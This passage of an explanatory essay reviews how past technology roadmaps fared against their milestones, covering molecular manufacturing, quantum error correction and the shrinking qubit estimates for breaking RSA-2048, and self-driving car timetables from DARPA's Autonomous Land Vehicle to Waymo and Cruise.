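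Zyvex, which took the scanning-probe route, can remove hydrogen with atomic precision and has grown small silicon structures on the exposed areas. Its main product has been a control system that lets other laboratories do this kind of patterning. This work is still in the first phase of Randall's own scheme.

Yet two of the products that Randall assigned to the third phase, which called for hundreds of parallel tips, arrived without them. One was a quantum bit made from a phosphorus atom placed in silicon. Randall noted that an Australian group was already working on this. The group, led by Michelle Simmons, continued with single tips, and its spin-off company reported an eleven-qubit processor in 2025. The other product was a tiny pore for reading DNA. Oxford Nanopore began supplying sequencers in the mid-2010s, but their pores are proteins made by bacteria, so nobody had to build them atom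 by atom. For sequencing, the thousand-tip array was a bypassed milestone, and the history of quantum computing has bypassed milestones too.

By 2025 physicists had written a new roadmap for building with the scanning tunnelling microscope, the *Roadmap on atomically-engineered quantum platforms*. The instrument and some of the techniques are the ones Randall described in 2007, but the purpose is now fundamental research and quantum technologies.

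### The parts that nobody took up

Mechanosynthesis in hard materials has advanced least. By 2007 theorists had designed a tool tip to place pairs of carbon atoms on diamond, but according to Randall nobody had made one or worked out how to reload it. Experimenters have since swapped single tin and silicon atoms at room temperature, and in 2019 a team from IBM and Oxford made a ring of eighteen carbon atoms by stripping other atoms from a larger molecule with a microscope tip. These results are impressive, but they involve only one or a few molecules and don't provide a process for building parts. A factory would need to repeat such operations trillions of times.

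No one assembled the pieces into a system either. The planners had expected the market to drive this. A company would sell a valuable niche product, use the revenue to develop a slightly more ambitious one, and continue in this way toward general manufacturing. Government money would help, they wrote, but "should not be counted on to replace the market drive".

In hindsight, this theory overlooked that the early products were worth having for their own sake, so the people who made them had little reason to take the next step on the roadmap. A vaccine designer has no use for a machine that builds ceramics. A quantum computing laboratory wants to place a few atoms very precisely, and a million tips would not help much. The early milestones attracted money from other fields, but the later ones needed a funder who wanted molecular manufacturing itself.

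### A plan without an owner

The planners did name candidates for that role. They wanted the office that coordinates federal nanotechnology to run a national programme, with new programme managers at the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health. They also suggested an agency modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm, and thousands of projects at $1 million each, hundreds at $10 million and tens at $100 million. The projects would cost at least several billion dollars in total, and no funder had agreed to provide the money. According to a notice at the front of the document, the views in it were personal and did not necessarily represent those of the contributors' employers.

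The Department of Energy came closest to responding officially. David Forrest, who had co-written several of the working-group papers, later joined the department. It held a workshop on atomically precise manufacturing in 2015 and then funded a handful of projects, including work at Zyvex. This effort was far smaller than the programme the planners had described.

The roadmap had no real gates either. Randall wrote that removing hydrogen with a success rate near 100 percent was "a prerequisite for parallel manufacturing", but nobody had the job of checking that condition or the power to withhold money until it was met.

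A roadmap without an owner, a budget or a gate can lapse without anyone having to account for it, as this one did when the range for Level 1 ran out in 2022. When the fusion programme fell behind, by contrast, Congress's auditors reported on it and the department had to publish a new plan. The only schedule that anyone clearly answered for was the release date of the roadmap document, which Foresight had promised for late 2006. Peterson (2008), in *Nanotechnology Roadmap for Atomically Precise Manufacturing Now Available*, announced the release more than a year late.

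At the launch, Allis reported, Randall said that people should judge the roadmap by how many tried to use it, and that its value would grow if the contributors came back and updated it. Foresight Institute still offers only the 2007 documents on its roadmap page. The planners modeled the roadmap on the chip makers' one, which its users revised regularly, but Burrows pointed out at the time that the chip roadmap had an existing industry behind it. Theory-led alignment agendas with few researchers are also at risk of going unrevised.

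### Two explanations

Drexler gave his own account of the field's history in *Radical Abundance* (2013). He argued that promoters of the federal nanotechnology programme had used the vision of building with atomic precision to win support, then spent most of the money on small particles and new materials. Public fear of runaway self-replicating machines, which his first book had helped to create, gave the programme's leaders a reason to distance themselves from that vision. Meanwhile, the progress he cared about continued in chemistry and molecular biology, where few people called it nanotechnology or tried to engineer whole systems.

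Critics think the design is the problem. Richard Jones, a physicist whom Battelle and Foresight list among the workshop participants, argued in *Soft Machines* (2004) that engineers cannot just shrink familiar machinery. At the molecular scale, everything shakes constantly and surfaces stick together. Cells exploit these effects with soft parts that assemble themselves in water, while rigid gears and bearings would have to work despite them. On this view, researchers neglected the hard route because they could see it was unpromising.

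Both accounts fit what happened. Jones would expect the soft, wet route to flourish and the diamond machinery to go nowhere, and they did. But the soft route also had medical funding, which would have favoured it even if the hard one were feasible. A serious, well-funded attempt at mechanosynthesis could separate the two explanations, and so far there have been only small ones. In 2008 a British research council gave Philip Moriarty's group in Nottingham a five-year grant to test some of the diamond calculations. One of its best-known results was a way to flip pairs of atoms on silicon, which is an easier surface to work with. Even the first steps proved difficult, which slightly favours the critics, but this is very thin evidence about what a programme of the size the planners wanted would have found.

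## What happened to the quantum computing roadmaps?

Unlike molecular manufacturing, whose roadmap had no owner, quantum computing has had roadmaps with owners since 2002. The first owner was an American intelligence research agency, and the later ones were the companies that build the machines.

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a *qubit* can hold a combination of both. A group of qubits can hold a combination of all the values that the same number of bits could store. This would let a quantum computer solve a few problems, such as simulating molecules and breaking the codes that protect internet traffic, far faster than an ordinary computer could with any known method.

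A *physical qubit* is a device such as a trapped atom or a small superconducting circuit. Even in good ones, errors occur about once in a thousand operations, and the most ambitious programs need billions. Researchers therefore want to build *logical qubits*, each of which spreads one qubit's information over many physical qubits. Measuring that information directly would destroy it, so they repeatedly check whether groups of neighbouring qubits are consistent with each other, and infer from the results where an error has probably occurred.

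These checks are operations too, so they can also go wrong. Spreading the information over more qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable if the physical error rate is below a certain *threshold*, and less reliable if it is above.

### The goals for 2007 and 2012

The Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), which funded research for American intelligence agencies, sponsored the first of these roadmaps. Its Quantum Information Science and Technology Experts Panel set goals for 2007 and 2012. By 2007, researchers were to encode a logical qubit, correct its errors repeatedly and transfer its state accurately to another set of physical qubits. By 2012, they were to run a *concatenated* code, which protects information in layers, so that each qubit in the outer code is itself a logical qubit. The panel thought the first goal would take about ten physical qubits and the second about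 50.

The panel agreed unanimously that it was too soon to pick a winning type of hardware, and that the best one might not have been invented yet. It also admitted that advances in theory were hard to schedule. In the 2004 edition, the panel considered a more aggressive timetable but decided against it, because going faster would have meant pursuing fewer approaches.

| Goal | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
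| Encode a logical qubit | 2007 | 1998, in nuclear spins |
| Correct it repeatedly | 2007 | 2011 for one type of error, 2021 for both types |
| Transfer its state accurately | 2007 | 2021 in a first version, 2024 with high accuracy |
| Run a concatenated code | 2012 | 2004, on four qubits instead of about 50 |

Researchers had managed the first step before the panel ever met. In 1998 the team behind *Experimental Realization of A Two Bit Phase Damping Quantum Code* encoded one qubit in two nuclear spins of a molecule in solution. Their code could detect an error but not repair it. As late as 2009, David DiVincenzo, a physicist at IBM who had served on the panel, wrote that suppressing noise in a modern, high-quality qubit "would be a very significant milestone". (DiVincenzo (2009), in *Fault tolerant architectures for superconducting qubits*, was reviewing how to build such a machine.)

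Experiments demonstrated repeated error correction with trapped ions in Innsbruck in 2011 and with superconducting circuits in 2015. Each handled only one of the two basic types of error. According to the review *Quantum Error Correction* (2019), neither made the stored information last longer. The panel had listed a longer lifetime as one of the requirements of its 2007 goal, so these experiments met the goal's wording without achieving its purpose. In 2021, a team at Honeywell repeatedly corrected both types of error on a machine with ten qubits, the number the panel had estimated for 2007.

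The panel had wanted the 2007 goal to show whether the technology could be scaled up. For superconducting circuits, that more important result came 17 years late. In 2023 Google enlarged a logical qubit from 17 physical qubits to 49, and its error rate fell only from about 3.0 to 2.9 percent per cycle. In 2024 the company used up to 101 qubits, and each increase in size roughly halved the error rate. The largest logical qubit also lasted more than twice as long as the best physical qubit in it.

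This delay happened because qubits made too many errors. In 2009 DiVincenzo put the error rate of a leading superconducting two-qubit device at around 3 percent, when the most promising design required less than 0.75 percent. Researchers got the error rate of individual operations below 1 percent by 2014, then needed another decade to make a whole grid of qubits work that well at the same time. A funding collapse like fusion's can't explain the delay, since spending on quantum computing grew over most of the period.

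### A technique the field largely replaced

Read literally, the roadmap's 2012 goal was met eight years early. In 2004 Boulant, Viola and colleagues, partly funded by ARDA, reported the first implementation of a concatenated code in *Experimental Implementation of a Concatenated Quantum Error-Correcting Code*, using four nuclear spins in crotonic acid. Two of the spins formed a pair that was immune to noise affecting both equally, and that pair served as one of the three qubits in an ordinary error-correcting code.

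This milestone was met only nominally. The panel had meant a machine with several logical qubits that could run a simple algorithm and approach the limit of what ordinary computers can simulate. Boulant and colleagues protected a single qubit against one type of error, which they introduced themselves. The extra layer's benefit was clear only on a measure that excluded the errors made in setting up the experiment.

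Concatenation had looked like the natural route because theorists had used it in the first proofs that reliable quantum computing was possible. DiVincenzo gives the arithmetic for a common seven-qubit code. If each physical operation fails with probability *p*, an encoded operation fails with probability of roughly 10,000 × *p*². If *p* is one in 100,000, one layer of encoding reduces the failure rate to one in a million, and a second layer reduces it to one in 100 million. (Two layers take 49 qubits for the data alone, close to the panel's figure of 50.) But if *p* is one in 1,000, the first layer raises the failure rate to one in 100, and a second layer raises it further.

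The threshold for this code is therefore about one in 10,000, assuming any two qubits can interact, however far apart. On a flat chip, where qubits interact only with their neighbours, DiVincenzo and colleagues found a threshold of about one in 100,000, which no laboratory was close to reaching.

The *surface code* spreads information across a flat grid instead of using layers. Each qubit interacts with its four nearest neighbours, and engineers add protection by using a larger patch. By 2009 simulations put the surface code's threshold at about 0.75 percent, several hundred times that of the concatenated code on a flat chip. Google used it in the 2023 and 2024 experiments.

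So the technique named in the 2012 goal became a bypassed milestone. The panel could not fairly have been expected to foresee this. Theorists had described the surface code by 2002, but mainly as a way to store information. It performed poorly at small sizes, and its early thresholds for computing were unremarkable. The method that made it attractive for computing came a few years later, and was the sort of advance the panel had said it could not schedule. The panel would have done better to name the result it wanted, such as a logical qubit that outlasts its component qubits, and leave the method open.

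Designers now sometimes return to concatenation by wrapping surface codes inside another code. IBM is building its future machines around a different family of codes that needs longer connections between qubits. A roadmap that named the surface code as a required step might also have become outdated.

The field reached the other parts of the 2012 goal in an unexpected order. In 2019 Google ran a 53-qubit machine without error correction, at about the limit of what ordinary computers could simulate. In December 2023 a group from Harvard and the company QuEra ran simple algorithms on up to 48 logical qubits. The second result is probably the closest match to what the panel had in mind for 2012.

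### The company roadmaps

Companies have since taken over most of the public planning.

| Company | Milestone | Due | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 127, 433 and 1,121 physical qubits | 2021, 2022, 2023 | Met on time |
| IBM | 200 logical qubits | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Google | Outperform ordinary computers on one task | None | Reached in 2019 |
| Google | Reduce errors by adding qubits | None | Reached in 2023, more convincingly in 2024 |
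| Google | Logical qubit that lasts a million steps | None | No completion date on Google's roadmap |
| QuEra | 10 logical qubits | 2024 | Passed in the laboratory in 2023 |
| QuEra | 30 logical and 3,000 physical qubits | 2025 | Shown only in separate experiments |
| QuEra | 100 logical and 10,000 physical qubits | 2026 | Almost certainly missed |
| PsiQuantum | Commercial quantum computer | 2025 | Missed |
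| Microsoft | Commercial quantum computer | 2023 | Missed |

IBM's 2020 roadmap is among the most punctual in any of these fields. Yet in December 2023, IBM reported that its 1,121-qubit chip, Condor, performed about as well as the 433-qubit chip before it. The same day, IBM introduced a 133-qubit chip with far fewer errors, and it based its later machines on that one. It then changed its measure of progress from qubit count to the number of operations a machine can run and, eventually, to logical qubits.

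*Roadmaps*, Quantum Benchmark Zoo's comparison of published plans, lists IBM's June 2025 targets as 120 physical qubits in 2025, 360 in 2026 and 1,080 in both 2027 and 2028, so the company did not intend to pass Condor's count again before 2029. IBM switched targets after meeting the old one, and the new one is harder, so it was not redefining a goal to avoid a miss. In August 2026 it was still aiming for 200 logical qubits in 2029 (Horsey 2026, *IBM Targets a 200-Logical-Qubit Processor for 2029 Launch*).

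Google Quantum AI's *Our quantum computing roadmap* sets out six milestones as conditions to meet, ending with a machine of a million physical qubits, and gives years only for the two that the company has reached. For the first, Google's machine took 200 seconds to do a calculation that Google estimated would take the best supercomputers 10,000 years. By 2024, a Chinese team had used conventional processors to do the same task faster than Google's machine, so the milestone was weaker than it had looked. The task also had no practical use.

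The third milestone is a logical qubit that can run a million steps with less than one error. Google's best logical qubit in 2024 failed about once in 700 cycles, so its error rate had to fall more than a thousandfold. The roadmap has no deadlines, so Google can't be late on it, though in 2021 the company announced that it was aiming for a useful error-corrected machine by 2029.

QuEra, which uses individual atoms as qubits, took the opposite approach in January 2024 and published numerical targets for each of the next three years. Its academic partners have produced impressive results, such as keeping an array of 3,000 atoms running for hours, but they did not combine this with 30 logical qubits in one machine. In November 2026, *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) put current quantum devices at hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits, well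 short of the 10,000 QuEra had planned for that year. By then QuEra had issued a new plan. In June, *AWS and QuEra lay out roadmap to fault-tolerant quantum computing* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that QuEra and Amazon's cloud business expected fault-tolerant computing within two years.

PsiQuantum and Microsoft both tried to skip the small, noisy machines. PsiQuantum, which computes with particles of light, said in 2021 that it expected a commercial machine by 2025, and in 2024 it agreed to have one running in Brisbane by the end of 2027. Microsoft said in 2018 that it would have a commercial quantum computer within five years. It was relying on a new kind of qubit with built-in protection against errors, but its Delft collaborators retracted a key paper in 2021. Microsoft published a new six-step roadmap in 2023. Quantum Benchmark Zoo lists the first step as complete and the second as complete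 but disputed, because other physicists doubt that the device works as Microsoft claims.

Their strategy might still work, since small noisy machines could turn out to be an unnecessary step. But in the meantime it gives outsiders very little to judge progress by, much like Helion's attempt to go straight to net electricity.

### Why qubit counts became hollow

*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi et al., 2026) notes that a machine without error correction can run thousands of operations, while breaking modern encryption requires billions. Adding more qubits with the same error rate does not close that gap. The ARDA panel had already written in 2004 that scaling up required both enough qubits and sufficiently precise operations. IBM's early targets covered only the number of qubits. Building big chips taught its engineers about wiring and cooling, but the qubit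 count was a poor measure of how close the company was to a useful computer. Companies also competed on qubit count, and measures tend to become less useful once people aim for them.

Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), a group mostly from Google, make a broader criticism in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. They compare the field to the early car industry, when steam, electric and petrol cars were still competing. They argue that progress in such a period comes in jumps that steady counts miss, as when a team gets its error rate below the threshold or learns to link separate modules.

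They apply the same argument to a proposed series of tests in which quantum computers would break longer and longer encryption keys, from 6 bits to 256. A team might solve all its scaling problems before it breaks even a 32-bit key and then quickly reach 256 bits, giving observers who were waiting for the intermediate results almost no warning.

Switching to logical qubits does not fully solve the problem, because companies can count those generously too. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, September 2026) describes a machine with 30 logical qubits made from 80 atoms. Its code could detect an error but not correct it, which normally means discarding the run and starting again. That is fine for short programs, but if the checks found an error in 1 percent of steps, only about four runs in 100,000 would complete a thousand steps. Many of the 48 logical qubits in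 the 2023 experiment had the same limitation.

Researchers are working on better measures. Ivezic's *QUOPS Benchmark* (2026) describes a Sandia benchmark that also measures the overhead of error correction on a given machine. DARPA has outside experts test companies' plans. Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for the quantum computing company Alice & Bob, suggest an intermediate code-breaking problem that ordinary computers can already solve. It uses every component of the full attack on modern encryption, whereas factoring very small numbers lets researchers take shortcuts.

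This test would be hard to pass without the capability it is meant to show, but it would come late. In the company's own design, it needs about 6,700 physical qubits, and the full attack needs only about three and a half times as many. Easier tests would give earlier results but would leave out some of the hard parts.

### The end point moved closer

The most common benchmark for a large quantum computer is whether it can break RSA-2048, an encryption standard that is secure only as long as nobody can find the two prime factors of a 2,048-bit number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could factor such numbers.

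His method factors a number by finding the length of a repeating pattern. To factor 77, for instance, it can take successive powers of 18 and keep only the remainder after dividing each by 77. The remainders repeat every 30 steps. Halfway through, at the fifteenth power, the remainder is 43. The numbers on either side of 43 are 42, which shares the factor 7 with 77, and 44, which shares the factor 11. For a 2,048-bit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer can work on all the powers at once and extract the pattern's length.

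In 2012 researchers estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer would take about a billion physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) reduced the estimate to 20 million. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) reduced it to under a million with the same assumptions about the hardware, though the calculation would take up to a week instead of eight hours.

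Much of the reduction came from better arithmetic. Most people in the field had assumed that working with a 2,048-bit number required at least 2,048 logical qubits. In 2024 three French researchers found a way to compute an approximate answer in small pieces, which cut the requirement to just over half that. Their version needed about a thousand times as many of the most resource-intensive operations as the 2019 method, and Gidney removed most of that increase. He also found denser ways to store idle qubits.

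Several estimates from 2026 are lower still:

| Published | Physical qubits for RSA-2048 | Time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, 0.1 percent error rate |
| May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same |
| February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Same error rate, long-range connections |
| October 2026 | About 23,000 | 3 days | "Cat" qubits that almost never suffer one type of error |

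The February figure is from Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, and the October figure is from Pappalardo and colleagues. In March, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gave an even lower minimum number of qubits for attacks on widely used encryption. With 26,000 atoms, one such attack might take a few days, but breaking RSA-2048 would take ten to a hundred times longer.

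These newer numbers are not directly comparable with the older ones, because the newer designs use fewer qubits but require better ones. The design from Webster and colleagues needs each qubit to connect to ten others, some of them far away on the chip. Pappalardo and colleagues assume that one type of error occurs about once a century in each qubit, which is far rarer than anyone has measured. If it occurred once an hour, their machine would need about 45,000 qubits. Babbush and colleagues estimate that breaking the elliptic-curve encryption behind Bitcoin would take half a million qubits on a simple grid. They think this would probably be easier to build than a machine with 100,000 qubits and complicated connections. Their judgement is reasonable, although Google has some stake in it because it builds simple grids.

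Between 2019 and 2025 alone, the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell twentyfold, and none of that reduction came from better machines. This makes the companies' final milestones hard to score. When Google announced in 2021 that it was working towards a million physical qubits, the best estimate at the time implied that such a machine would be about 20 times too small to break RSA-2048. By 2025 it would have been big enough, though Google had not changed its target. A hardware team could fall years behind its schedule and still reach the goal on time because theorists had made the goal easier. In fusion, the big surprises mostly made the goal harder.

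Outsiders may also find it harder to follow this progress. Babbush and colleagues kept their improved method secret for security reasons and published only a mathematical proof that it exists. They expect companies and governments to disclose less as the machines get closer to being able to break real encryption.

In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Those discoveries, rather than any quantum computer, led both companies to move up their own switch to quantum-resistant encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

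## What happened to the self-driving car timetables?

Self-driving cars arrived, mostly years late and in far fewer places than their developers had promised. People in San Francisco and Phoenix now hail cars with no driver every day. The timetables for self-driving cars are therefore easier to score than those for fusion or molecular manufacturing, because nobody can yet buy electricity from a fusion plant.

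### The six levels

Most of these timetables use a scale from SAE International, an engineering society that published it in 2014.

| Level | Name | Who drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | The person, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The person, while the car either steers or controls its speed |
| 2 | Partial automation | The car steers and controls its speed, but the person must watch the road |
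| 3 | Conditional automation | The car, in certain conditions, but the person must take over on request |
| 4 | High automation | The car, in certain conditions, with no need for a person to take over |
| 5 | Full automation | The car, wherever and whenever a person could drive |

Responsibility for driving shifts between Levels 2 and 3. The guide *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the rule for levels up to 2: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the complete driving task, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

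SAE meant the levels as a classification, not as the order in which products should reach the market. A company can build a Level 4 taxi without ever selling a Level 3 car. But the leaflet that introduced the standard, SAE International's *Automated driving*, described "a step-wise progression through the levels", and many people read them as stages to complete in order. American road safety regulators adopted the scale, and European planners assigned dates to its levels.

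The scale also doesn't measure the range of places and conditions in which a vehicle can drive itself. A shuttle that runs along one street in good weather is at Level 4, and so is a taxi that covers all of San Francisco day and night.

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

Staged targets for driverless vehicles are much older than the SAE levels. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) planned about a decade of work on machine intelligence, with a self-driving vehicle as one of its three military applications. It described a scout vehicle that could find its own way across 50 km of terrain at up to 60 km/h.

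The planners estimated the computing power needed by scaling up from laboratory experiments. Navigation would need a program with about 6,500 hand-written rules that could apply 7,000 rules a second, while existing programs averaged 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. Vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional computers then managed 30 to 40 million. The planners expected demanding yearly demonstrations to "pull" these advances out of the laboratories.

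Leighty and Lane (1985), in *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles*, listed the demonstrations:

| Year | Goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Follow 2 km of paved road at up to 10 km/h | Met |
| 1986 | Drive 5 km of road at up to 20 km/h, avoiding small fixed objects | 4 km at 10 km/h; the speed and the obstacles came in 1987 |
| 1987 | Plan and drive 5 km of open desert at up to 5 km/h | First cross-country drive in August, then trips of several kilometres at 3.5 to 5 km/h |
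| 1988 | Plan and drive 20 km through a road network, using landmarks | DARPA cancelled the programme in April |
| 1989 | Cross 20 km of desert with obstacles at up to 10 km/h | Not attempted |
| 1990 | Drive 20 km through woodland and 50 km on roads, at up to 50 km/h | Not attempted |

For the first three years the vehicle stayed fairly close to this schedule. In its November 1987 demonstration it averaged 14 km/h, 4 km/h faster than required, and steered around plastic trash cans. A review panel arrived the next day. *Strategic Computing*, Roland's (2002) history of the programme, reports that the computer vision researcher Takeo Kanade praised the engineers but called the programme "too much demo-driven". The contractor, Martin Marietta, was spending much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques that it could assemble in time for the next demonstration. The new research that the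 demonstrations were supposed to drive mostly proceeded separately from them.

DARPA quietly dropped the milestones on the panel's advice. It kept the vehicle as a test bed, but few researchers wanted to use it, and the Army had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle. The first phase had cost over $13 million.

The cross-country results were also weaker than they looked. *Historical Perspective*, an appendix to a later review of military robot vehicles, explains that the organisers chose routes with no obstacles too small for the vehicle to detect. Even on these routes, the vehicle completed only about three quarters of its runs. The milestones were partly hollow because the vehicle reached its speeds only on terrain chosen to suit its sensors.

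A different method reached the road speeds soon afterwards. At Carnegie Mellon University, a neural network called ALVINN learned to steer from examples of a person driving, and by 1991 it could follow roads at over 80 km/h. It did this without the large set of hand-written rules that the plan had set as a milestone. The 1983 planners could hardly have scheduled this approach, because neural networks had been out of favour in vision research for nearly 20 years.

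### Prizes instead of stages

In 2000 Congress set a goal for a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. The military fell far short, but the goal prompted DARPA to hold a competition that specified a result and a prize and let entrants choose their method.

On 13 March 2004, 15 vehicles set out on a 142-mile DARPA race through the Mojave Desert, and the best got 7.5 miles. The next day, DARPA announced a second race. Five vehicles finished that 132-mile course 18 months later, and Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours. In the 2007 Urban Challenge, vehicles had to obey traffic rules and deal with other moving cars in a staged city, and six of the 11 finalists completed the course. DARPA (2014) credits the contests with bringing in people from outside its usual contractors.

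This rapid progress persuaded many people that the hard part was over. Google started its self-driving project in 2009 and hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. But the Urban Challenge took place on a closed military base, with no pedestrians or traffic lights, and each vehicle had to drive only about 60 miles.

### The promises

The dated promises that followed came mostly from company executives speaking to customers, investors or the press.

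| Source | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | You could "count on one hand" the years until ordinary people experienced self-driving cars | Selected Phoenix residents rode with a safety driver from 2017; driverless rides opened to the public there in October 2020 |
| Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume Level 4 car, with no steering wheel or pedals, in a ride service in 2021 | Postponed to 2022, then abandoned |
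| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2016 | A demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York, with nobody touching the controls, by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis from its subsidiary Cruise, on a large scale in dense cities, in 2019 | Small driverless service in San Francisco from 2022; GM ended its funding in 2024 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | Robotaxis in 2020, and more than a million of them | Service opened in June 2025 with safety monitors; first rides without them in January 2026; the fleet is nowhere near a million |
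| ERTRAC, the European road transport research council, 2015 and 2017 | Roughly: Level 3 on motorways by 2020, Level 4 there by the mid-2020s, Level 5 around 2030 | Level 3 in small numbers from 2021; Level 4 in taxis instead of private cars; no Level 5 |

Of the forecasts in the table, Brin's came closest to being accurate. He was right for a few hundred families in Phoenix if riding with a safety driver counts as experiencing a self-driving car. Otherwise, his date was about three years too early.

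Several of these dates served purposes besides forecasting. Tesla was already charging customers for a "full self-driving" option in 2016, and GM was making its case to investors. GM said its 2019 launch depended on its rate of progress continuing, but headlines tended to omit that condition. Ford's chief executive admitted in April 2019 that the company had overestimated how soon autonomous vehicles would arrive, and said the first ones would have narrow uses because the problem was so complex.

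ERTRAC's plans are the only true staged roadmaps in the table. They set out separate paths for private cars, goods vehicles and urban transport, and on the private-car path each level followed the one below. Level 3 turned out to be a poor intermediate step. Honda leased about 100 Level 3 cars in Japan in 2021. In 2022, Mercedes began selling a system in Germany that could drive in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, but left it out of its updated flagship car in 2026 because few customers wanted it. Most companies that reached Level 4 did so without selling Level 3.

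### Common cases and rare ones

A short demonstration is unlikely to reveal mistakes that a public service would make every day. Suppose a car makes one serious mistake every 10,000 miles. It would complete a 60-mile course like the Urban Challenge without one more than 99 times out of 100. A fleet of 1,000 such cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would average ten serious mistakes daily.

To get from the demonstration to the fleet, engineers have to handle situations that are individually rare but collectively common. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Cars from Waymo, as Google's project has been called since 2016, could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind and stationary cars blocked the streets, a problem that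 testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed.

The worst events are also the hardest to measure. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If *R* is the probability of getting through one mile without a death, the probability of getting through *n* miles is *R*ⁿ. To have 95 percent confidence that the cars are at least as safe as people, that probability has to fall to 5 percent:

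*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*R*) ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

The required distance is 3 divided by the death rate. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years to cover it, assuming nobody dies. By the same method, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

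Injury rates can be tested with fewer miles. Drivers were involved in 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough. But Google had driven only 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, less than a year before Ford announced its date.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before releasing their cars. Their calculation also treats the car as fixed, whereas companies keep changing the software, and it is debatable how many of the old miles count after a major update. For anyone writing a timetable, this means that "as safe as a human driver" cannot work as an ordinary gate before launch. Companies have to launch on indirect evidence, such as simulations and injury rates, and learn the death rate from the service itself. (Developers testing AI models for rare failures have a similar problem.)

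### Waymo and Cruise

Google originally considered selling a system that would drive on motorways while the owner supervised. Around 2012 it lent cars with the system to employees, who promised to pay attention and knew that cameras were recording them. The recordings showed people using their phones, putting on make-up and, in at least one case, sleeping. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, said drivers found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them.

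The better the system got, the less its users watched the road, so improving a supervised product could make it more dangerous for a time. Google dropped the supervised product and worked only on cars that would not need a driver. It skipped Levels 2 and 3 as products, but it still relied on human supervision in testing and employed trained safety drivers for years. Alphabet, its parent company, had to fund the project without much revenue from it, and the first driverless service open to the public came eleven years after the project began.

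Tesla took the opposite route by selling a supervised system to hundreds of thousands of drivers and using data from their cars to improve it. This brought in money and exposed the system to a huge variety of road situations, but it relied on drivers staying attentive, which Google's employees had failed to do.

Cruise chose the same route as Waymo and failed. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car, which braked but struck her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and followed its usual procedure of pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet. A human driver would almost certainly have stayed put.

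Cruise made things much worse by not telling regulators clearly about the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, the company stopped operating nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxis, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

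One rare case only partly explains that outcome. Cruise had been expanding quickly to many cities, and San Francisco officials had complained for months about its cars blocking traffic and fire engines. Cruise might have survived the crash if regulators had trusted it.

### The position in late 2026

Waymo had opened in 14 cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg estimated its fleet at more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in some of the newest cities (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In late October, the company added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

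California publishes the best independent figures. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, about 357,000 a week. The service is popular, but nearly half of the miles carried no passenger, so it may still be expensive to run.

Waymo compared its crashes over 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, with those expected of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had roughly 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and about 80 percent fewer with any injury. The company did the analysis itself, but it published the data, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. At the average human rate, 127 million miles would bring only about 1.4 deaths, so even a record of no deaths would have been weak evidence of a lower death rate.

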